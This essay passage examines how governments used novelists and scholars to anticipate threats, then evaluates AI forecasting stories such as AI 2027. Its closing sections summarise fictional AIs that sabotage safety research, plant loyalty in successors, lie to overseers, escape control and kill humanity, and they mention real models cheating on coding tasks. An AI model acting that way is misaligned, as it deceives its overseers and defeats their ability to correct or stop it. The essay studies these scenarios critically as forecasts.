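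These numbers are evidence against the view that an alert reader should have spotted the plot in the files. They are weaker evidence against the four steps, because indicators help analysts cope with noise. An analyst watching for suspected extremists at flight schools only has to notice the few reports on that subject, two of which came in within about a month, rather than interpret 46 reports a day. However, this works only if the list of indicators is short. If the Counterterrorist Center had prepared for 50 kinds of attack, with five indicators for each, it would have had 250 things to watch for, and much of the noise would have returned.

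So much depends on which possibilities the analysts would have considered most dangerous. Suicide hijacking could reasonably have been among them, because a 1995 national intelligence estimate had listed civil aviation, the White House, the Capitol and Wall Street as vulnerable, and al Qaeda was already using suicide bombers. But nobody can know whether it would have made a shortlist in 1999.

The Commission's best reply to Posner is that the methods for detecting surprise attacks "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". If nobody had applied them to hijacked aircraft, the attacks cannot show either that prevention had reached its limits or that the methods would have worked. A commissioner asked Clarke whether news of Moussaoui's flight training would have affected efforts to protect airliners. He answered "I don't know", but soon added that he would like to think he could have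 connected the dots. He also testified that his January 2001 proposals would not have prevented the attacks, even if the new administration had adopted them all the next day.

### Between the idea and the defence

In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that governments are surprised both by dangers that occur to no one and by those that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of". Suicide hijacking was mostly a danger of the second kind. The FAA reacted to specific, credible threats but did not look for weaknesses. NORAD prepared for hijacked planes only if they came from overseas. The Counterterrorist Center's 30 to 40 analysts worked mostly on how to collect intelligence, and the head of its new branch for strategic assessment started work on 10 September 2001. The commissioners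 concluded that no one in the government was responsible for giving broad warnings about weaknesses at home.

The government therefore had several scenarios but no threat model. Nobody had the job of taking a scenario such as the FAA's, working out what the attackers would need, and telling the FBI what to look for and the airlines what to change. Nobody had to decide how much protection was worth paying for, either. The FAA's analysts may have been right to call a suicide hijacking unlikely, since terrorists had never flown an airliner into anything. But even an unlikely attack can justify a stronger cockpit door if it would kill enough people and the door is cheap enough. Clarke could hold meetings and run exercises, but he could not make the Treasury approve a plan or the budget office fund it.

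More imagination would not have supplied this authority or money. *The 9/11 Commission Report*, testimony to Congress from the Brookings Institution, similarly argues that good intelligence also depends on judgement, common sense, police patrols and a proper allocation of resources. Some governments nevertheless employed novelists to think up more threats.

In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1982) argued from cases such as Pearl Harbor and the German invasion of Russia that surprise attacks happen because political leaders disbelieve warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. The colleagues who thought Clarke was nuts fit this explanation, but the government could believe a warning. In December 1999 Jordanian authorities arrested 16 al Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and an American customs officer caught Ahmed Ressam bringing in explosives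 from Canada for an attack on Los Angeles airport. For a few weeks the FBI shared what it knew, and local police and airport managers received information they had not seen before.

The arrests were not the only reason for this response, because people were already anxious about computer failures at the millennium. But the commissioners thought it mattered at least as much that everyone knew the authorities had caught an actual terrorist in the United States. No novel or exercise had produced a similar response. It did not last, and Clarke complained that stopping the attacks had left him without the deaths he needed to persuade Congress and the budget office to provide money.

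Schelling also remarked that people rarely rise to an occasion until they are sure it is one, and that real life, unlike films, has no music to signal the moment. The crews on the first planes had been trained to expect an ordinary hijacking. The passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened in New York, and within about half an hour they attacked the hijackers, who crashed the plane about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

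## Governments that hired novelists

The United States, France and Germany have used fiction to anticipate threats. American officials invited thriller writers to imagine terrorist attacks, the French armed forces commissioned science fiction about wars between 2030 and 2060, and the German defence ministry had literary scholars search novels for signs of coming conflicts. The 9/11 Commission encouraged this kind of work by calling for imagination to be made routine, although all three American programmes began before its report.

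| Programme | Who took part | What they produced | Who received it | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA Red Cell, since 2001 | Mainly CIA analysts | Unconventional analysis and scenarios | Senior officials | Make those officials uncomfortable |
| Analytic Red Cell, active in 2004 | Novelists, scientists and security officers | Imaginary attacks | Department of Homeland Security | Think of new ways terrorists might attack |
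| Sigma, since 1992 | Unpaid science fiction writers | Talks and advice | Several departments and agencies | "Be creative and disruptive" |
| Project Cassandra, since 2017 | Literary scholars | A map of tensions in selected regions | German defence ministry | Detect conflicts three to five years ahead |
| Red Team Défense, 2019–2023 | Science fiction authors and illustrators | Illustrated scenarios, some of them secret | French armed forces and the public | Widen the range of futures they consider |

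None of the five seems to have published a count of its successes and failures. Most would find it hard to make one, because their aims, such as making officials uncomfortable or getting them to consider more futures, can be met even if the ideas are bad. Only Project Cassandra has an aim that events could show it had missed.

### Red cells in Washington

George Tenet, the CIA's director, set up the agency's Red Cell within two days of the 11 September attacks. The security scholar Micah Zenko said at the Council on Foreign Relations that it began with six or seven people, and that Tenet wanted work so different from the agency's usual analysis that it would "piss off" senior officials. The Red Cell did not hire novelists. Clement, writing in a CIA journal, says that most members were the agency's own analysts, and that they started with terrorism but later covered most regions and subjects.

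One former Red Cell member became a novelist. He says in WORLD's *Red Cell insider* that if an analyst had warned on 10 September 2001 that terrorists would fly several aircraft into buildings, people would probably have laughed at him, but two days later they would have treated him as a prophet. Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration had considered suicide hijackings years earlier, however, so the government lacked people who would listen as well as people with ideas. A unit that has the director's permission to annoy people may help get such warnings heard.

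The Department of Homeland Security went further and invited outsiders. *Homeland Security Employs Imagination* (2009), a blog post summarising a June 2004 *Washington Post* report, describes how the department's Analytic Red Cell worked. About 20 people met for a day in leased offices near Washington and split into small groups, each with its own question. The guests included philosophers, software programmers, a pop musician and a thriller writer.

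Brad Meltzer, who writes conspiracy thrillers, attended a session in 2004 in a group that included a chemist, a psychologist, a Secret Service officer and some intelligence staff. The organisers named a target and asked how the group would attack it. In The New Republic's *Novel Approach*, Meltzer said that he would offer his craziest idea, the Secret Service officer would move the attack to a place with a real security flaw, and the chemist would reject a chemical that dispersed too quickly in the air.

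So the group checked only whether the attacks in its stories could work. It also needed to know whether terrorists were likely to try them. Fawaz Gerges, who had interviewed convicted terrorists, told The New Republic that they showed surprisingly little strategic skill. One of the men behind the assassination of the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat called the plot amateurish and its success a miracle. A chemist and a Secret Service officer who improve a novelist's plot will probably produce a better plan than most terrorists could. The psychiatrist and terrorism researcher Marc Sageman turned down invitations to such exercises because the participants usually had "overactive imaginations".

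The programme's director, Jon Nowick, defended it by saying, "We paint a picture where there are no dots to connect". This is reasonable if the picture gives investigators something to look for. The New Republic objected that the fewer facts people have, the more likely their imagination is to mislead them, and that policymakers may then take money from bigger risks to act on what they imagine. In Roll Call's *How Creative Thinking Could Help Prevent the Next 9/11*, Brad Thor, another thriller writer who took part, called the programme the most aggressive and forward-thinking he had ever seen the federal government set up, but he did not name a weakness that it had found.

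### Sigma's advice

Arlan Andrews, an engineer and science fiction writer, founded the group Sigma in 1992 while working in the White House science office. He thought panels at science fiction conventions discussed more realistic futures than government forecasters did. He first recruited nine other authors, all with doctorates so that officials would take them seriously. ASIS International's *The Future of Threat Predictions* reports that membership later grew to 35, and that the group advised Homeland Security, the Pentagon, NASA and intelligence agencies that Andrews could not name.

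In 2007 Homeland Security called on five of the writers, including Larry Niven, Jerry Pournelle and Greg Bear. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Failure of Imagination* (2007) asked why Tom Clancy was not among them, since he had written about an airliner hitting the Capitol.

Sigma's members may not discuss their government work, but they have made some predictions in public. At a Homeland Security conference, the novelist Michael Swanwick gave a 50-50 chance that somebody could crash a space shuttle into a major city. The shuttles stopped flying in 2011 without any such attack. One miss is weak evidence against a 50% forecast, but the estimate was very high for an attack that required control of one of the most closely guarded vehicles in the world. Bear predicted that drought would drive many more people across the southern border of the United States, but he gave no number or date, so it is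 hard to judge whether he was wrong.

Charles Gannon imagined terrorists releasing smallpox and anthrax while a train leaked radioactive material. The scenario depends on too many coincidences to be a good forecast, but it could still be a good test of whether hospitals and emergency crews can cope with several disasters at once.

ASIS International defends the writers with a list of inventions that appeared first in science fiction, such as the atomic bomb, satellites and mobile phones. But the list leaves out everything that science fiction writers imagined and nobody built, such as Sigma's idea for a field over all of Iraq that would disable every explosive except American ones.

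### Schneier's case against movie plots

The security expert Bruce Schneier uses the term "movie-plot threat" for a specific, vivid attack of the sort a film might show. His main objection to defending against such threats is that the attacker often just moves elsewhere. If a city spends its money guarding a stadium because somebody imagined an attack there, terrorists can attack a railway station instead. Investigators can stop a plot by following suspects and their money, and ambulance crews can treat the injured, whatever the target or method of attack.

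A reader commenting on Schneier's 2007 blog post about the Sigma writers gave an example with invented numbers. If 100 novelists produce 100 plots and each plot costs $1 million to prevent, the government will spend $100 million on defences that the same novelists can easily get round with 100 more plots.

The arithmetic is right only if each plot needs its own defence, which is not always true. A stronger cockpit door would have helped against several of the hijackings that American officials imagined before 2001, though not against the airline captain in Clancy's novel. Another commenter suggested that a collection of plots is useful only if it reliably shows where the plots share a point of failure. Looking for those shared points would be a better use of Homeland Security's sessions than judging each plot separately.

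Schneier also thinks that inventing plots makes people overestimate the danger. In *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* (2009), he cites four experiments in which Magne Jørgensen found that analysing more risks could make software engineers more optimistic about their projects. This was perhaps because they thought of the serious risks first and finished with minor ones, which then came to mind most easily. Schneier argues that imagining terrorist attacks has the opposite effect, because people start with the obvious attacks and finish with outlandish, vivid disasters over which they feel they have no control.

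This is plausible, but Jørgensen did not test it. The same biases also explain both optimism about software and alarm about terrorism a little too easily. The experiments on unpacking a risk into parts are better evidence for Schneier's conclusion because they directly tested the effect of a list.

Schneier does accept that brainstorming about scenarios can lead to new insights, and he approved of a Homeland Security conference in May 2009 where science fiction writers helped attendees think differently about security. He thought this was a better use of the writers' skills than inventing a few more of the "zillions of ways" terrorists could strike.

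Roll Call supports the use of writers, but one of its examples suits Schneier's argument just as well. Rick Rescorla, a retired army officer, was head of security for the bank Morgan Stanley at the World Trade Center. Drawing partly on research for a novel, he foresaw an attack on the towers from the air, probably by a cargo plane. He was wrong about the type of plane, but that hardly mattered for the evacuation, which he died helping to lead on 11 September. Evacuating a tower quickly is also useful after a bomb or a fire.

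### Project Cassandra's readings

In the German programme, Project Cassandra, scholars read existing novels. Jürgen Wertheimer, a professor of literature at Tübingen, leads the project and named it after the Trojan prophet whom nobody believed. The Global Ethic Institute has run it with the defence ministry since 2017.

Wertheimer (2024), in *Das Cassandra-Projekt*, argues that literary texts can reveal hidden tensions several years before they turn violent, because authors notice feelings that statistics don't measure. He gives the example of Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), which stirred a generation across Europe. He thinks readers responded to its picture of a frustrated young man because the old order was already breaking down, and the French Revolution followed 15 years later. But there was no such revolution in Germany, where Goethe wrote the book, or in most of the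 other countries where people read it. Anyone who took the novel's popularity as a warning of revolution would have been wrong more often than right.

The researchers first read texts closely and score them for features such as emotional manipulation, myth-making and the portrayal of other groups as enemies. They also look at how a society treats its books, including prizes, print runs, scandals and censorship. They put the results on a colour-coded "Conflict and Emotion Map" for officials. Finally, they work with authors on stories that undermine propaganda. Wertheimer's model for this is a graffiti writer from the time of the Balkan wars who answered the official inscription "This is Serbia" with "Idiot, this is the post office".

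Much of this avoids the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence, because a government's decision to ban a novel is a fact about the country even though the novel's events are invented. Wertheimer's slides, *Project Cassandra* (2024), include the case of Akram Aylisli, an Azerbaijani writer who went overnight from national celebrity to enemy of the state when he published a novel about massacres of Armenians in 2012. His treatment was real evidence of hostility towards Armenians, and Azerbaijan and Armenia went to war in 2020. However, the two countries had already fought in the early 1990s and never made peace, so a forecaster would have expected trouble even without reading novels.

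The slides also cite a Clancy thriller in which a Russian leader retakes Crimea, destabilises eastern Ukraine and finally turns on Kyiv. The plot strikingly resembles later events, but Clancy was American, so his success does not support the theory that writers absorb the hidden moods of their own societies. His *Debt of Honor*, the novel with the attack on the Capitol, also describes a war between the United States and Japan, which has to count as a failed prediction if the Ukrainian plot counts as a successful one.

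### Scoring a warning

A fair test needs forecasts recorded in advance. Most of the project's published case studies are retrospective, covering Kosovo and Serbia from 1970 to 1999 and two Nigerian conflicts from 2009 to 2019. The researchers already knew most of what had happened when they chose which signs mattered, so hindsight could easily have influenced their choices. A study of Algeria around its 2019 election crisis may come closer to a forecast, but the institute does not say what the researchers predicted, or when. Neither its website nor the project's lists any dated forecasts or any failures.

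Wertheimer's later warning about Algeria shows the difficulty, because it gives no deadline or probability and so can never turn out wrong. He writes that the pandemic had only suspended the 2019 protest movement, and that strong revolutionary forces could break out at a suitable moment.

Project Cassandra replies that "Literature is not clairvoyance" and that it shows potentials rather than predicting events. This limit is fair, but Wertheimer does not keep to it. He writes that a quick look at the map shows whether a violent national revolution is about to start or the coming demonstrations will fizzle out, and whether it would be wise to prepare an evacuation. An official who used the map this way would be relying on a forecast and would need to know how often such forecasts had been right.

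The official would also need a base rate. The political scientist John Mueller, writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, counted only four wars between states in 30 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one new war anywhere within five years is about 49% (1 − e^(−4/6)), but the chance for any particular pair of countries is usually tiny. A dated forecast that named the right pair would be impressive, unless the forecaster had also made dozens of wrong ones.

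Violence within countries is much more common, especially in the unstable regions the project studies. Someone who predicts violence in the Sahel within five years will almost certainly be right, whatever they have read. A better test is whether the map predicts violence more accurately than assuming each region will stay about as violent as it has been recently.

The defence ministry had what it needed to make this comparison. Deutscher Bundestag's *„Big Data“ und Software zur Vorhersage von „Krisen“ bei der Bundeswehr* (2018), a government reply to members of parliament, describes another ministry study, which developed crisis-forecasting software with IBM. The software looked six to 18 months ahead and used three databases of armed conflicts, terrorist attacks and other political events. The ministry could have dated every warning on Wertheimer's map and checked it against the same databases.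 The forecast period for any warnings from the project's first three years would have ended by 2025.

The ministry's other forecasters were also cautious. Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Only a sound data basis provides good forecasts* (2022) reports that Carlo Masala, who manages an early-warning centre at the armed forces' university in Munich, said the centre aimed to give early indications of crises that could escalate, not to predict wars. These indications can also be scored, by counting how many preceded a crisis and how many crises came without any early indication.

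### P-Nation and other French futures

Military planners sometimes have to think decades ahead. In *La Red Team Défense*, Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022) give the example of a nuclear-missile submarine, which takes more than 20 years to develop and then patrols for about 30. One whose design began in 2022 will have to cope with the conflicts of the 2070s. All three worked for the organisations behind Red Team Défense, and they present it as an addition to ordinary forecasting, which has usually failed over such long periods.

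The French defence ministry launched Red Team Defense in 2019. The team had ten writers and artists, according to Protothema's *French sci-fi writers set out to “scare” the military establishment*. None had military experience. Université PSL, a Paris university, recruited them and arranged for scientists and officers to brief them. More than 50 experts helped over three seasons, according to Université PSL's *A Final Season for Red Team Defense*. The defence minister, Florence Parly, told the team to "astonish us". They took ideas the armed forces had considered unthinkable, followed the consequences to an extreme, and turned the results into stories with videos and illustrations.

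In *P-Nation*, one of the first scenarios, environmental disasters in the 2030s drive millions from their homes. Governments respond by implanting tracking chips in their citizens. Climate refugees whom no country will accept gather at sea, and people who refuse the chips join them. They build floating shanty towns and gradually organise into the first nation without territory. To survive, the P-Nation hacks computers, attacks industrial sites and raids the coast for supplies. The traditional powers have to find new ways to fight it.

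The whole sequence is very unlikely, because it needs the disasters, the chips, the floating towns and a common government at sea. Roussié and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and say that the programme should open up the range of possibilities, not reduce uncertainty about the future. Some of the questions the story raises are worth asking even if it never happens, such as what a navy that plans to deter its enemies by threatening their territory would do about an enemy that has none.

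They also say that a scenario has to be believable, or officers would spend the whole discussion on whether it could happen. For the same reason, the team made videos and other objects to help the audience accept key moments. This probably makes the discussion livelier, but the experiments on stories and judgement suggest that it also makes the scenario seem more likely. At some point, a threat modeller needs to have the argument about plausibility that the organisers wanted to avoid.

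Roussié and colleagues cite a new military energy strategy from about September 2020 and a January 2021 report on climate and the armed forces as signs that *P-Nation* dealt with an urgent subject. The team presented the scenario in December 2020, after the strategy and only weeks before the report. The two documents show that the ministry was already thinking about climate change, not that the story prompted it to.

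In *The French army's Red Team program*, Michaud (2025) describes the programme as a bet on "dysperformativity". A dysperformative story provokes people into preventing what it describes, whereas a performative one helps to bring it about. This describes the purpose of many warnings well, but it makes success very hard to judge. If a floating nation attacks France, the writers foresaw it, and if none appears, they may have prevented it. To tell prevention from a bad guess, someone would have to trace a particular decision back to the story. The armed forces may have such evidence, since part of the work is secret. Michaud asks what disadvantages this paradoxical view of the future might have for an organisation that needs to be efficient and pragmatic.

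### The army to the rescue

Another of the early scenarios, *Chronicle of a Foretold Cultural Death*, depicts people retreating into "safe spheres", isolated virtual communities in which everyone lives in a personalised reality. Society falls apart, and civilian institutions cannot stop it. The army eventually dismantles the spheres and restores a shared reality and a united nation.

The political scientist Eric Sangar (2025) argues in *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* that the Red Team's stories present civilian institutions as inadequate and the army as the only body able to hold the country together. He calls this "exceptionalist militarism", meaning that armed forces justify expanding their influence by claiming to be uniquely suited to deal with threats to a nation's existence. Some people in France were already receptive to this message,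 and in 2021 a group of retired French generals had published an open letter warning of civilisational collapse.

Unlike most such programmes, the French one published many of its scenarios. The book of the first season became a bestseller, and the press often praised it. Sangar takes this as a sign that the stories reach people, but he does not measure whether readers came to want a more powerful army. The writers may also have given soldiers the leading part for a simpler reason, since the armed forces had asked for stories about threats they might have to face.

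Even so, the bias could distort a threat model. A planner who starts from the safe spheres will ask how soldiers should shut them down, and may never consider whether a court or a regulator could have acted years earlier. Some French commentary echoes the message. Theatrum Belli's *Et si l’armée était le seul endroit où l’on est encore capable* (July 2026) asks whether the army is the only place in France where people can still think ahead, and cites the Red Team as an example of the army's disruptive thinking. The article is about planning and does not suggest that soldiers should govern.

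Publishing the stories also has an advantage, because Sangar could examine and object to them. Nobody outside the American government can do that with Sigma's confidential advice.

### Thought-provoking compared with what?

Emmanuel Chiva, who started the French programme, said that such experiments help France anticipate strategic surprises "or at least prepare for them". Meltzer and Thor clearly found their sessions stimulating. If the goal was to provoke thought, this is enough to show that the programmes succeeded, but almost any well-run meeting of clever people would do the same.

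To find out what the novelists added, an agency would have to compare sessions with and without them. In Meltzer's group, the Secret Service officer already knew about the security flaw and might have mentioned it even if no novelist had been there. Homeland Security could have held ten sessions with writers and ten with only specialists. Experts who didn't know which session each idea came from could then have judged which ideas revealed a serious weakness not already on the department's list. The French armed forces could have asked officers to write down their main concerns before reading a scenario, then checked a year later whether any plan had changed because of it.

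Red teams can also work on questions that have a factual answer, unlike "How would you attack this target?" A Council on Foreign Relations summary of Zenko's book on red teams mentions independent analyses that estimated the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan. The 2011 raid showed that he was.

How much evidence a government should ask for depends on how it uses the stories. A day of brainstorming takes few resources, and one useful idea can make up for many silly ones if somebody has the authority to reject the silly ones. The government needs much better evidence before it spends millions of dollars on preventing a scenario that a novelist invented, or evacuates its citizens from a country because a map based on that country's literature shows a higher risk.

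## AI forecasts written as stories

Project Cassandra's published warnings had no deadlines, so nobody could prove them wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes stories about the future of AI that include many dates, so readers can check them against events. He posted *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and later led the team that wrote *AI 2027* (April 2025). Much of the first story has come true, and AI has since developed as the opening of the second describes, but somewhat more slowly. *AI 2027* later describes AI systems taking over the world and killing nearly everyone, and readers have to decide how much the accurate predictions should make them believe that part.

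### Why forecasters write stories

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a history of the coming year, assumed it had happened, and then wrote the next year's. He observed that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality "proceeds from past to future". Working forwards, he had to date each event, decide who caused it, and check that it followed from earlier events.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about how his predictions turned out. Kokotajlo said that people who argue about a "fast" or "slow" takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching people to far surpassing them, often talk past each other. He said comparing stories could show them where they disagree. Writing a story can also raise a question nobody has asked. Kokotajlo thought about what chatbots would say about their own feelings only because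 his story had reached the point where people would be asking them.

He also gives a more doubtful reason, that a possibility may look crazy until he writes it out and finds that "each of these steps makes perfect sense". The forecasters in Istanbul who read about an invasion of Poland may have felt the same. Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is much less likely to come true than a few specific claims, and he admits in the 2021 essay that he kept some events he found implausible because he couldn't think of better ones.

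### What the 2021 story got right

| Prediction | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | It did so in late 2022, against people who did not know they were playing a machine |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Most factories were late and the shortage got worse |
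| Developers gain more from letting models work for longer than from making them bigger | 2025 | Largely right |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into rival territories | 2024–2026 | Mostly did not happen |
| AI assistants do serious paid work | 2026 | Right |

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, said in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but then listed several exceptions. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) gives a fuller count. Of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, it rated 19 completely right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. The share rated completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

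The grader spent about an hour scoring the predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*. A stricter grader might have given lower scores. Even so, Kokotajlo foresaw the progression from chatbots to AI agents when few people were discussing it. He wrote the essay for a workshop on such stories, and a fair test of the method would also score the other participants' stories, because people remember this one for having done well.

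The grader's impression was that Kokotajlo predicted technology better than its effects on society. That matters for *AI 2027* because its later chapters depend heavily on what governments and companies decide.

### The plot of AI 2027

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They drafted the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started over.

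The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company. In 2025 its AI agents are unreliable assistants that can do tasks such as ordering a burrito. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 helps the company improve its algorithms 50% faster. China steals the next model, Agent-2, in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any person. Its reasoning is no longer in written English, so its developers cannot simply read it. By June the company is making a year's algorithmic progress every month.

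Agent-4 arrives in September and surpasses every human AI researcher. Its training rewarded success and the appearance of honesty, and it has developed its own goals. It plans to make its successor loyal to it instead of to OpenBrain. Older models find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and in October a whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

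In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins people's trust by giving excellent advice. They gradually hand it control of the economy and the armed forces. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their rival AIs with a shared one, which secretly serves the two AIs' goals rather than either country's. In mid-2030 the shared AI kills humanity with biological weapons. Unlike *The Terminator*, the story has no long war and no human victory.

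In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain then cuts the private link between copies of Agent-4, questions them separately, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is much less capable but reasons in English that people can read. A superintelligent descendant of Safer-1 arrives in April 2028, and people stay in control, although the researchers cannot be sure their safety methods have worked.

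### What the models support

The story was published alongside separate forecasts. One of them, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler model extends a trend that METR measured in AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks the AI can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025 a leading model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, and they estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years on such tasks. That is 80,000 times as long, or just over 16 doublings. If each doubling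 took 4.5 months, the growth would take 73 months and end in about April 2031.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same doublings take 37 months and end in about April 2028. Even an infinite number of doublings would fit into 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon would become infinite before the end of 2028. Lifland gave this accelerating pattern a 45% chance, the same as the steady one. He and Jurkovic pointed out that progress had been faster since 2024, though they had few data points. They also noted that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two. These points support expecting some acceleration, but not the particular figure of 10%, which nearly halves the wait. The calculations leave out the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast, and the help AI gives to AI research.

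The other model starts from the point when AI masters a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, then adds time for each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are bad at guessing which skills a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. One reply is that this has happened before, but earlier tests were more obviously far from real work. Lifland allowed only 5.5 months for gaps he had not thought of, while outside forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed almost 15. The longer allowance seems wiser because people tend to underrate whatever a list leaves out.

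*AI 2027* and the model behind it also contained mistakes. A bug in the code exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way, which shifted the model's median by about nine months. A graph in *AI 2027* did not show a real run of the model and was later replaced. After criticism in May 2025, Lifland moved the medians of his two models from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. Lifland and Jurkovic now warn that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

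Even before these corrections, the story's superhuman coder arrived earlier than the forecasters expected. It arrives in March 2027, but after considering factors outside the models, Jurkovic had a median of 2028, Lifland 2030 and FutureSearch 2033. Lifland explained the difference to Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. When the team started writing, Kokotajlo's median for the automation of all human work was about 2027. His median had moved later by the time they published, but changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work, so they mostly kept them. The team defends 2027 as the single most likely year, which it can be even if the event will probably come later.

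| Part of the story | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | A forecast that the authors made early and built into the story |
| A superhuman coder in March 2027 | Models in which 2027 was among the likeliest years, though the overall medians were later |
| Superintelligence by December 2027 | A takeoff forecast, with the warning that the change could be about five times slower or faster |
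| The AI's goals | One hypothesis among several, to which Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% |
| The 6–4 vote | The authors' judgement, and the need for a point where the endings divide |
| Biological weapons in 2030 | One method the authors chose for a takeover they thought would succeed anyway |

### One storyline among many

Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* suggests reading it either as a forecast or as speculative fiction that tries to convert its readers. Scott Alexander rewrote the scenario in a more engaging style, so the two readings are hard to separate. A livelier story gets more people to think about the forecast, but it probably also makes them believe it more than the evidence justifies.

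Lifland told Filan that if an author always picks the most likely event for each month, nothing strange happens in the story. But an event with a 3% chance each month has a 52% chance of happening within two years (1 − 0.97²⁴). A realistic story therefore needs some improbable events, though the author will probably choose the wrong ones. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have had too few improbable events.

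*AI 2027* includes a hopeful ending partly so that readers would not think its writers more certain of disaster than they were. The writers tried to produce a hopeful ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but they could not make the politics realistic. They also offered prizes for rival scenarios. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* on its blog. This scenario has four competitors, while *AI 2027* concentrates on two. It addresses the complaint about a single storyline better than it addresses doubts about the speed of progress, because it also begins in early 2027.

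### How the authors scored themselves

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* puts real progress at roughly 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, superintelligence would arrive 49 months after the story's publication, in mid-2029, instead of 32 months after, in December 2027. They also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moved their estimate for the end of the takeoff to mid-2030.

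In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecasters grade their own work by averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions would have given them a better result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought it was a worse measure. They were surprised by slow progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, where they had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025. They published every quantitative prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so outsiders can check the grading.

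Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

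In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecast timelines slightly. It was somewhat more confident in them because it had improved its model and had better evidence.

### Why accurate dates do not confirm the takeover

The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event up to the vote in October 2027. If all those events happened on time, they would be equally strong evidence for the ending in which people survive and the one in which they die.

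If a story's timeline proves accurate, that can still raise the estimated probability of a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 20% chance to fast progress followed by a takeover, 30% to fast progress without one, and 50% to slow progress, which they assume is safe. If they then see results that are three times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow, their probabilities become 30%, 45% and 25%. The chance of a takeover has risen by half because fast progress is now more likely, but the chance of a takeover if progress is fast is still 40%.

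They would need evidence about what AI systems try to do and whether people can correct them to change that 40%. The AI agent incidents of 2026 are more relevant to those questions than any benchmark score. When Collier asked how much his record should make her trust *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either". He noted that the later story covers fewer years but more technological change, including new kinds of AI and an explosion in their abilities. His record is therefore better evidence about the arrival of AI agents than about what a superintelligent agent would do.

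### Sable and the unpredictable route

Yudkowsky and Soares use a story differently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its second part follows Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developer's control, gathers money and human helpers, and eventually causes human extinction. The story illustrates an argument they make elsewhere in the book, that a superintelligence built with present methods would have goals nobody intended and would defeat anyone who got in its way. They do not expect real events to follow the story's course.

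One view is that the outcome of superhuman AI is easier to predict than the steps leading to it, just as a beginner can predict that a chess program will win but not which moves it will make. *AI 2027* also compares a superhuman AI to a much better chess player, but says that stopping at the abstract claim would have lost much of the project's value.

Barnett and colleagues object that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts how future superintelligences will behave but predicts nothing about earlier systems. They found that the chapter making the main case for misalignment contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, and effectively no empirical research. The book's online appendix does list real behaviour, such as models cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that such faults are human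 rather than alien, and that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone.

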